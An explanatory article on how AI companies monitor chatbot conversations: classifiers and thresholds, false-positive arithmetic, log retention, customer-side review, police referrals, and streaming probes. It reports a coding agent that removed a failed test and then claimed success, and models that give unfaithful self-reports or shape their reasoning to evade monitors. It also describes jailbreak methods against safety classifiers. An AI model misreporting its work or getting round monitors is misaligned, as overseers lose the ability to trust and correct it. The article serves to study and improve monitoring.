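# Monitoring live chatbot conversations when the model cannot reliably explain itself

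## What is being monitored, and why not just ask the model?

Chatbot monitoring means recording conversations between people and a language model, scoring them with software while they are still going on, and examining them afterwards. A language model is a program that produces text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose ChatGPT and Claude are the chat services that come up most often in this field, both monitor conversations, and both have too many for people to read them all. Anthropic's monitoring programs, for example, must process trillions of tokens, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Programs therefore do most of the reading, and people see what the programs pick out.

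### From a first message to a flag

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write to a former girlfriend who owes him money. The model drafts a polite letter. His message and the model's reply make up one *turn*. In the second turn, he mentions that she has moved away and blocked his number, and he asks for a firmer letter. In the third, he asks how people work out where a photograph was taken. The model first writes a few lines of reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, in which it describes locating photographs as a common hobby. It then writes an answer about shop signs, number plates and the direction of shadows.

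The third turn seems harmless by itself, but after the other two it looks like a search for a woman who wants no contact. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the general point that a request can seem ordinary alone but mean something else after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. A monitor therefore works better if it judges an *exchange*, meaning a model reply together with the conversation that led to it.

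The company's servers keep a *log*, a record of the conversation and the data attached to it, such as the time, the account and any scores. The scores come from *classifiers*, programs that assign a conversation, or part of one, a score or a label such as "harmful". Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models. Some work from a written prompt and others have had extra training. Several can run at once, each checking for one type of violation.

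Suppose a stalking classifier scores this conversation 0.05 after the first turn, 0.35 after the second and 0.85 after the third. The company has set a *threshold* of 0.8, so the third score raises a *flag*, the signal that a score has passed the threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would have raised the flag one turn earlier, but it would also have flagged many people who were only writing angry letters. Operators also fail to catch content that should be blocked. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI attributed such cases to a classifier that underestimated severity, and said it was tuning its thresholds.

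The classifier in this story reads text. Others read the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Engineers call a small classifier of this kind a *probe*. Anyone with access to the log can read the text later, but the activations are lost once the model finishes unless the system is set up to store them.

### Misuse, distress, and misbehaviour by the model

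The man with the photograph seems to be misusing the model. Most people think of misuse first, and it is often hard to detect from the words alone. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) relays a case in which Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked help with a grant application. The project involved the chikungunya virus and gain-of-function research, which can in theory make a virus more transmissible or deadly, and the proposed site was a military research institute. Anthropic itself said that similar research could lead to better vaccines, so a reader can't tell what the applicant intends from the wording of such an application.

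Operators also look for users who are coming to harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods mature. Flags for users at risk call for a different response than flags for misuse. In August 2025, OpenAI was sending conversations in which a user planned to hurt other people to human reviewers, who could ban the account and refer the case to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer self-harm cases to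 the police, to protect users' privacy.

Monitoring also covers the model's own conduct. This matters most with *agents*, models that carry out tasks by editing files and running commands, because they can do things that no user asked for. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, a language model applying a written rubric found severe overselling (claims of more success than the transcript supports) in 1.8% and severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9%. In Transluce's own traffic the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on where the sessions come from. In one session, an agent removed a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

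The same log can be used for all of these searches, but they may need different detectors. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the data company Snowflake distinguishes a person who directs an agent towards an unauthorised goal from an agent that exceeds or misreads a legitimate one. Snowflake built its detector for the first case and says it is not a general detector of misbehaving agents. Telling the two cases apart requires the whole sequence of events, because a deleted database looks the same whether the person or the agent decided to delete it.

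### Stopping a reply, or reading it later

The effect of a flag depends on when the monitor runs. A live monitor can change what the user gets. Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the model from responding. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training. For agents that work alone for hours or days, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the whole run of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

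A live monitor's mistakes affect the user immediately. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was downgraded to another model, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says Anthropic had known that the classifiers would block many legitimate biology questions and send them to a less capable model, but accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

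A monitor that runs after a reply has been sent cannot withhold it, but it can examine several conversations together. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about an account as a whole, which can reveal behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. In the invented case, a live monitor could have withheld the advice about shadows. A later review would be too late for that, but it might find four more chats about the same woman. A false flag at this stage doesn't block anyone, but it takes up a reviewer's time and may put an innocent person's conversation in front of a stranger.

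### One in ten thousand

How many false flags to expect is a matter of arithmetic, and the result surprises most people the first time. It takes three measures:

- *Recall* is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are in fact harmful.

Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 94 of the harmful conversations, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of the 10,093 flagged conversations are harmful. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

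In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful. Perfect recall would barely help here: it would lift precision from 0.93% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% lifts it to about 16%. For half of the flags to be right, the monitor could afford only about one false flag per 10,600 harmless conversations.

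The base rate matters just as much. Every row of the table assumes a hypothetical monitor with 94% recall. The base rate in the third row is OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, and the one in the fourth is Transluce's rate of severe overselling.

| Harmful cases per million | False-positive rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
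| 100 | 0.05% | 94 | 500 | 16% |
| 500 | 1% | 470 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 18,000 | 1% | 16,920 | 9,820 | 63% |

So a monitor that would be useless as the sole ground for banning accounts might work quite well for catching agents that exaggerate. Low precision also occurs in real data. Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal data and confirmed 21, about 3.4%. It found that 561 were authorised engineering and security work, and the rest stayed unresolved. The company does not present this figure as the detector's accuracy in production. It treats a flag as a reason to investigate, which seems the only sensible approach.

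False-positive rate and recall are harder to measure than the table suggests. A small test provides little evidence about a low false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags none of 300 harmless test conversations could still have a true rate of 1%. Measuring recall on live traffic would require a list of all the harmful conversations, including those that every monitor missed. No operator has that list, so companies use artificial test cases or the flags of a stronger classifier instead.

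### Two questions for the model

Existing monitoring systems give many false alarms, so asking the model itself looks attractive. The model has already processed the whole conversation, can follow context that a small classifier misses, and answers in plain sentences. Anthropic has been doing this with Claude since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system appends after each reply. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, what priority it should have for human review and whether Claude refused, and adds one sentence on what led to the assessment. The technique adds little computation because the model's processed form of the conversation is still in memory, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues expect it to improve as the models do. It does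 not currently block conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes it as passive monitoring that flags conversations for later investigation.

In a fourth turn of the invented chat, the man uploads a picture of a balcony and asks which city it shows. This time the model refuses. One could then ask the model whether the man is trying to find somebody who has cut off contact, and why it refused.

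An answer to the first question is a claim about the transcript, so anyone with the log can read the same four turns and agree or object. Even trained readers may well disagree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, though they could all see what they were disagreeing about. A *self-assessment*, the model's verdict on whether a conversation it took part in is harmful, is also mostly a claim about the transcript.

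The model's verdict can still be wrong for reasons peculiar to that model. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that persuades the model to cooperate may also distort its review a moment later, whereas a separate classifier has not been persuaded. The classifier is only partly independent, because it also reads the attacker's text, but a trick tuned to one model may not work on another.

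The explanation "I refused because you said that she had blocked your number" is a claim about what caused the model's refusal. The log can't settle whether it is true, because it shows only that the man mentioned the blocked number and that the model later refused. To test the claim, somebody has to delete the remark, rerun the conversation many times (replies vary by chance) and check whether refusals become rarer. If the model refuses just as often without the remark, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded sensible. An explanation is *faithful* if it states what the answer actually depended on. The wider term *self-report* covers any statement by a model about its own reasoning, motives or internal state.

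A self-report can go wrong in several ways. One is that the model may lack access to the causes of its behavior. A refusal, for example, results from an enormous number of activations, and the model can produce text without keeping track of which ones mattered. When asked why it refused, it generates more text by the same method. It can still access parts of the earlier computation, but experiments are needed to determine whether it can use them to explain the refusal accurately.

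The model may also produce a plausible story. An outsider who had only the log could guess that the blocked number was the reason, and a model trained on a lot of human writing can make the same guess. The guess will often be right, which makes the problem harder to notice, because a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model had any special access to its own workings.

Some causes of a response lie outside the model. For example, a classifier's score may lead the operator's software to add an instruction to the system prompt or send the request to a different model. Whichever model is asked to explain the response has no access to that score unless someone supplies it.

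The model may also misreport information it had available. In the Transluce session with the missing test, the agent noted the removal in its reasoning but reported success in its summary for the user. Reading the chain of thought would have caught this. But The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* points out that this kind of monitoring works only if models cannot reshape their reasoning on purpose. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Anthropic took this, together with the model's skill at covert side tasks, as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

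One record can contain both kinds of claim. In Claude's self-assessment, a reviewer can check the verdict, the type of harm, the priority and the note on refusal against the log. The closing sentence, on what led to the assessment, can be read as a claim about causes. Using that sentence to find a passage worth reading does little harm if it is wrong, but copying it into a case file as the reason for the flag records an explanation that nobody has checked.

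## What is recorded, and who reads it?

A reviewer judges a flagged conversation from its log and so can't consider anything the log leaves out. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard formats for the data that software records about its own operation. One of these formats covers calls to language models and gives a fair idea of what a basic log contains.

### Inside a log

In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a *span* is the record of one call from an application to a model. Every span must name the operation (such as "chat") and the provider (such as "openai"), and the span for a failed call must also give an error type, such as a timeout. The span's name should include the model the application asked for. The software should also record a conversation identifier, a string that links the messages of one conversation, when it has one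 readily available. A companion format, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, can hold the definitions of the tools a model can call, such as a weather lookup that takes a city and a temperature unit.

None of these fields contains the text of the conversation. Under an older version of the OpenTelemetry text, software may capture users' messages and the model's replies only if the application has enabled it. Two reasons are the size of the data and privacy, since people type sensitive things that they don't want sent to a monitoring service. A developer who never enabled message capture would record the invented stalking conversation as four successful chat calls with the same identifier. Without that identifier, nothing in the records would connect the question about photographs to the angry letters. OpenTelemetry gives the format the status "Development", so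 it may still change.

A safety team needs a good deal more than this to judge an exchange:

- the text of the messages, with any uploaded files
- the system instructions as they stood for that particular reply, with anything that the operator's software added
- the model's tool calls and what came back from them
- the chain of thought
- the version of the model that actually answered
- the classifiers' scores
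- identifiers for the account and the session

Operators store much of a chatbot conversation. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian report on Anthropic's newest monitoring system for businesses, describes stored safety records that can include prompts, replies and the model's reasoning.

Even a full log has gaps. The man in the invented chat told the model that his former girlfriend had blocked his number, but the log can't show whether she is afraid of him or whether he is writing a novel. It identifies an account, not the person using it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that a thief with a company's stolen access key sends requests that each look ordinary. A reviewer of this conversation would not know if the man opened a second account or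 asked a different company's chatbot about the shop signs.

Replies can also be missing from the record. Many chat services let users regenerate a reply. If the log keeps only the last version, it may show a refusal even though the user has already read an answer. A user may also delete the whole conversation. Unless the operator saved the activations, nobody can later run a new probe on the original computation.

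### Thirty days, two years, seven years

How long the text is kept depends on the product, the model and whether a classifier flagged it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the retention periods for consumers, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists those for businesses. The API in the table is the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model.

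| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| A chat that the user deletes | Gone from the user's history at once, from Anthropic's storage within 30 days |
| Consumer chats that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| API prompts and replies, by default | Up to 30 days |
| API prompts and replies under zero retention | Not stored once the reply has gone out |
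| Text of a chat flagged as a policy violation | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |

The scores can outlast the text by five years. If Anthropic keeps both for the full period allowed for each, a flag from 2026 will still be on file in 2032, when nobody can reread the conversation to check whether the flag was right.

*Zero data retention* is a contract under which the operator does not store a business customer's prompts and replies after answering. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, to enforce its usage policy. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may also keep the text of a flagged session for up to two years. The contract covers only some services and excludes, for example, files uploaded for later use and requests submitted in bulk for later processing. Consumer accounts are not eligible.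 OpenAI makes a similar promise to eligible business customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), with an exception for suspected images of child abuse.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default on its most capable models, which it calls *Covered Models*. Its *Covered Models* page listed six in November, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps their prompts and replies for at least 30 days because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks show up only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A monitor that discards each request immediately after reading it cannot connect the variations.

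That is a good argument for keeping data for some time, but it doesn't show that the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not claimed it does.

### Who may open the file

Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations of business customers who had to give up zero retention. It says a small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log records every access. Eligible customers can get audit logs of this access, which would let them check at least part of these claims.

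When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, that company may hold the records instead of the model's developer. Amazon stores and processes the retained data from its Bedrock service itself and does not share it with the companies whose models it hosts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Under a July 2025 version of Microsoft's rules for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft emails a customer once it has confirmed abuse, and usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem before cutting off access. Customers with highly confidential data can ask Microsoft not to store their prompts or have people review them.

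Employers may also hold copies. According to Anthropic, transcripts of work sessions on employees' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, stay available to the employer for six years by default. Some people read conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. Business Today relays reports that contractors hired to judge the accuracy of edits by Microsoft Copilot's image editor could see users' prompts, uploaded photographs and the edited results. Some of the material was sexual, disturbing or possibly illegal.

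### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The 30-day rule caused trouble for banks, law firms and hospitals. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents or unpublished financial information. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had foreseen that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta on 23 November. More than 100 customers helped design it. Their main request, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, was that if a person had to look at flagged material, it should be one of their own people.

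The system works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and the model's replies go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies.
2. Monitoring software scans the stored data from time to time. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that these are occasional 15-minute scans by Anthropic software that the cloud service runs.
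3. The software looks for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, or an agent breaking into systems that its user never asked it to touch.
4. If it finds one, it creates a *Safety Case*. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains such things as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or replies.
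5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform it has seven calendar days to respond.

The text and the alert therefore go to different people:

| Party | What it gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | The stored conversations, while it scans them | Data from services outside EFS |
| Anthropic's staff | An alert, monitoring metadata and the customer's report | Prompts and replies |
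| The customer's security team | The Safety Case, and whatever it knows about the employee or project involved | Other customers' activity |

Accounts differ on how the customer's team reviews flagged conversations. Abdullahi says the team reviews the flagged transcripts. Exame, citing the product documentation, reports that the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both could be true if the staff use the transcript identifiers to find the same conversations in their company's other records. But a customer that kept no other records would then have little to investigate beyond a category of harm and an identifier.

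The arrangement helps a bank because an employee who already has clearance reads the sensitive conversation and can find out within an hour whether the alarming commands came from an authorised security test. An outside reviewer might never learn that. The bank also has to do the reviewing, including checking the many false alarms expected when real incidents are rare.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't check a customer's report that a case was a false alarm, because it doesn't have the text. It has also promised not to train models or classifiers on the data, so it can't use conversations that customers clear to teach a classifier what not to flag. If the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, they receive the detailed case, while Anthropic has only the alert.

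Attacks that span several customers look even harder to detect. Anthropic's case for keeping data rested partly on the need to compare accounts. In September it described an operation that targeted about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). If each customer's transcripts stay in separate storage, Anthropic's staff would presumably have to spot such a campaign from metadata. An attacker inside one organisation could also try to evade the scans by waiting between steps, and Anthropic hasn't published how long a period the scans cover.

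According to Abdullahi, the beta leaves out uploaded files, the results of bulk requests, the containers in which the model runs code, and the session data of Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts. These exclusions leave a sizeable gap in a system meant partly to catch misbehaving agents. The beta doesn't cover ordinary users either, so the conversation of the man asking about shop signs would still be on Anthropic's servers.

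OpenAI is building a similar system called Private Safety Processing. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), which describes an early test. OpenAI says customers who want to use the system with zero retention must supply their own storage. A second version is for customers OpenAI has notified that a model is no longer eligible for zero retention. In that version, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs, but no person reads them unless the law requires it. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts from itself even while its systems process them.

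### From a flag to the police

When a consumer's conversation is flagged, someone who works for the operator reviews it. The reviewer may clear the flag or refer the case, which can lead to a warning or a ban. In a few cases the company calls the police. According to Business Today, Anthropic reserves the right to share a user's information in an emergency if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury.

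In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reported messages that a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, had sent to Claude. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) retells her arrest report from coverage in Gizmodo and The Next Web. At 5:10 on a Saturday morning, she told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after one o'clock the next night, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and reviewers read them because they were so severe. After the company's report, deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

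The log recorded what she wrote and when she wrote it. The reviewer inferred that the threat was credible. She may have meant it, or she may have been venting to a program she considered private, and the log would contain the same sentences either way. I would not expect any classifier to tell which was true from the text alone.

She faces a felony charge of making a written threat of violence but has not been convicted. Florida law sets a different test from Anthropic's. According to Business Today, it requires that the threat be one another person may view. A court will have to decide whether a message to a chatbot qualifies, and the answer could depend on the fact that Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged chats.

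Six weeks earlier, on a Friday afternoon in August, a man had told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned his account and notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. He told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking, and as of 4 September he had not been arrested or charged. Brinsa, who writes about chatbot failures, doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case, but he objects that its policies state what the company may do without saying who decides, how fast, by what threshold, or what happens to the conversations that fall short of it. Speed matters in a case like the San Francisco one, where more than three days passed between the message and the call to police. The public can't tell whether that delay came before or after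 a person read the flag.

OpenAI's safety team flagged the account of an eighteen-year-old former pupil for conversations about gun violence before she carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI did not alert the police because it judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, Business Today reports. Its published test was an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The province claims in a lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that a call to the police could have prevented the shooting. Altman apologised to the community of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026, according to a TechCrunch report that Brinsa cites.

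It is hard to judge whether OpenAI's threshold was too high, because the public record doesn't show how many people had similar conversations about guns and then harmed no one.

OpenAI had a different policy for self-harm, which is the subject of the Raine lawsuit. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that no safeguard ended the conversations.

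A score of 90% here is a classifier's confidence that a message contains self-harm content, not the probability that the writer will die. The weekly counts may have been more informative than any single score, because they suggest that he was getting worse. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, so the dispute is about what else the flags should have triggered, such as ending the conversation or messaging his parents. In its court response of November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

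## How does a classifier judge a reply as it is written?

Chat services usually *stream* replies, which means they show each piece of text as the model produces it. Anything a live monitor lets through appears on the user's screen a moment later. The monitor therefore has to decide whether to withhold the advice about shop signs and shadows while the model is still writing, based on only part of the answer.

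Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor in unusual detail. It covers four versions, each meant to fix a weakness in an earlier one. The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifier should permit and block, and language models use this list to write artificial conversations for training. The list concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so even a classifier that worked perfectly would not flag the man looking for his former girlfriend.

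### Reading the reply together with the prompt

The oldest of the four versions had an input classifier that read the user's prompt and an output classifier that read the model's reply without seeing the prompt. Attackers found they could evade the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through innocent material, and the output classifier by getting the model to answer in coded language that made little sense without the prompt.

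These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This did not reassure the researchers much, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find a trick that reduces the model's accuracy less.

Their remedy was the *exchange classifier*, which reads prompt and reply together, in three steps:

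1. It reads the prompt before the model has answered.
2. As the model writes, it takes in the new tokens in batches and scores the reply so far, with the prompt still in view.
3. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the reply.

Rereading the whole conversation for every batch would be slow, so the system keeps the processed form of the earlier text in memory (*caching*) and processes only the new tokens in each batch. Anthropic didn't need to train a new classifier because its existing input classifier worked well when given the reply as well as the prompt.

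Anthropic tested each version by paying outsiders to attack it, a practice called *red-teaming*. The attackers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards on most questions in a field. They had eight target questions about weapons, and language models graded the answers against a list of key details. The researchers counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

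Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries. Two is a small number to base a rate on, but the drop fits the reasoning behind the change. The exchange classifier also took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, because a larger model now had to process the replies.

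### A cheap reader in front of an expensive one

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every exchange spends most of the money on harmless requests, such as cake recipes and homework. A *cascade* saves some of that money by having a cheap classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms because its flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

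An earlier Anthropic study of prompts, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the cost as

total cost = cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage,

where f is the share of harmless exchanges that go on to the second stage. In Anthropic's first cascade for whole exchanges, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The complete system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a factor of 3, so the cascade itself contributed less than the headline figure suggests.

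A cascade also gives attackers a new target, the weak first model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets it to classify a prompt as harmless, the strong model never checks that prompt. A fixed set of test prompts may not reveal this problem, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to fool that first model.

The paid attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade, nearly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None was universal, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty results reflect only what the participants could do, and other attackers may be more capable.

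### Scoring every token with a probe

With 77% of the cost in the first stage, the next step was to make that stage almost free. The guarded model computes activations for every token anyway, and a probe can read them. After token t, the probe takes the activations from all the model's layers as one long list of numbers, ψ_t. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

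z_t = W · ψ_t + b

The score z_t is a *logit*, a number that converts to a probability through the formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 means 50%, −3 means about 5% and 3 means about 95%. The activations at token t depend on everything the model has read and written so far, so the probe gets the context without processing the text of the conversation.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In Anthropic's tests, a probe that read every layer caught more attacks than one that read only some layers.

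Scores for single tokens are noisy, and a live monitor has many chances to be wrong. Tests of streaming monitors commonly count a reply as unsafe if the monitor flags it at any point, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies this rule to the monitors it compares. A monitor that wrongly flags one token in 100,000 would cut off about 2% of harmless 2,000-token replies if its errors were independent.

Anthropic therefore trained the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

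z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16

If fifteen tokens score −3 and one outlier scores 13, the average is −2, which triggers nothing. Averaging also delays detection by a few words. If the scores jump from −3 to 3 when harmful text begins, the average first rises above zero at the ninth harmful token. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average:

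a_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × a_(t−1)

Here α sets how quickly old scores fade. The software stores only one number between tokens, whereas the window requires the last 16 scores. In the earlier study of prompts, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues applied a running average with α = 0.5 to probabilities instead of logits. At that setting, the score from eight tokens ago makes up about 0.2% of the current average.

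That study also found that a probe that averaged over the whole text performed worse than the smallest separate classifier in the comparison, because a dangerous passage is only a tiny part of a long prompt. When the probe used the highest value of the running average as its final score, it did better than a classifier that the researchers estimated used 2% as much compute as the main model.

### Why a harmless opening should stay harmless

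Each example used to train the probe has one label, "harmful" or "harmless", for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. The friendly opening sentence of a harmful exchange is therefore labeled harmful too. A classifier that waits for the whole reply doesn't have this problem.

Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one explains how to make a weapon and the other explains how to store bleach safely. Ordinary training gives every position equal weight, so the probe is trained on that paragraph once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless". Its error is lowest when it gives the harmless paragraph a 50% probability of being harmful. A live monitor trained this way would rate many ordinary openings as suspicious.

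Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by giving the positions different weights in the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

w_t = e^(z̄_t ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of e^(z̄_s ÷ τ) over all positions s)

loss = sum over t of w_t × error at t

The error at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The first formula is a *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, giving higher scores more weight. A very low *temperature* τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a very high one makes the weights almost equal. Anthropic used τ = 1.

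Take an exchange with four positions whose smoothed scores are −4, −3, 2 and 3:

| Smoothed score | Probability of harm | Weight | Error if the label is "harmful" | Error if the label is "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 5% | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.73 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose the exchange is harmful, but its first two positions are a harmless opening. The plain average of the errors is 1.81, nearly all of it from the opening, so ordinary training would push the probe to find harm there. The weighted loss is only 0.08 because the probe has already found the harmful part. Training with this loss mostly leaves the opening alone, as it should.

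If the exchange is harmless, the last two scores are a false alarm. The weighted loss is then 2.79, about twice the plain average of 1.31, so training corrects the probe sharply. This suits live use, where one confident mistake is enough to cut off a reply.

Because the weights are relative, the probe can still learn from a harmful exchange that it misses altogether. Even if every score is negative, the weights add up to 1, and most of the weight falls on the stretch with the highest score. Training then raises the score there, which gives the probe a starting point even if the harm is elsewhere.

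Smoothing and softmax weighting each lowered the share of attacks that got past the probe, and using both worked best. The researchers tested this on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after much of the harmful answer had appeared, so the real success rate of attacks may be higher than they reported.

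### Finding the first harmful token

Another way to handle replies that open innocently is to find where the harm begins. Alibaba's Qwen Team did this for a family of free, downloadable safety classifiers, described in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The streaming version is a separate language model that reads the conversation alongside the chatbot and labels each new token "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe".

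To label individual tokens for training, the team cut off each harmful reply after every token and had several language models continue from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the team suspected that the harm had already begun. But models sometimes continue an innocent sentence in a harmful way, so another model judged the text up to the cut without guessing what might follow. The first token at which both tests indicated harm became the boundary, and the team labeled the tokens before it safe and those after it harmful.

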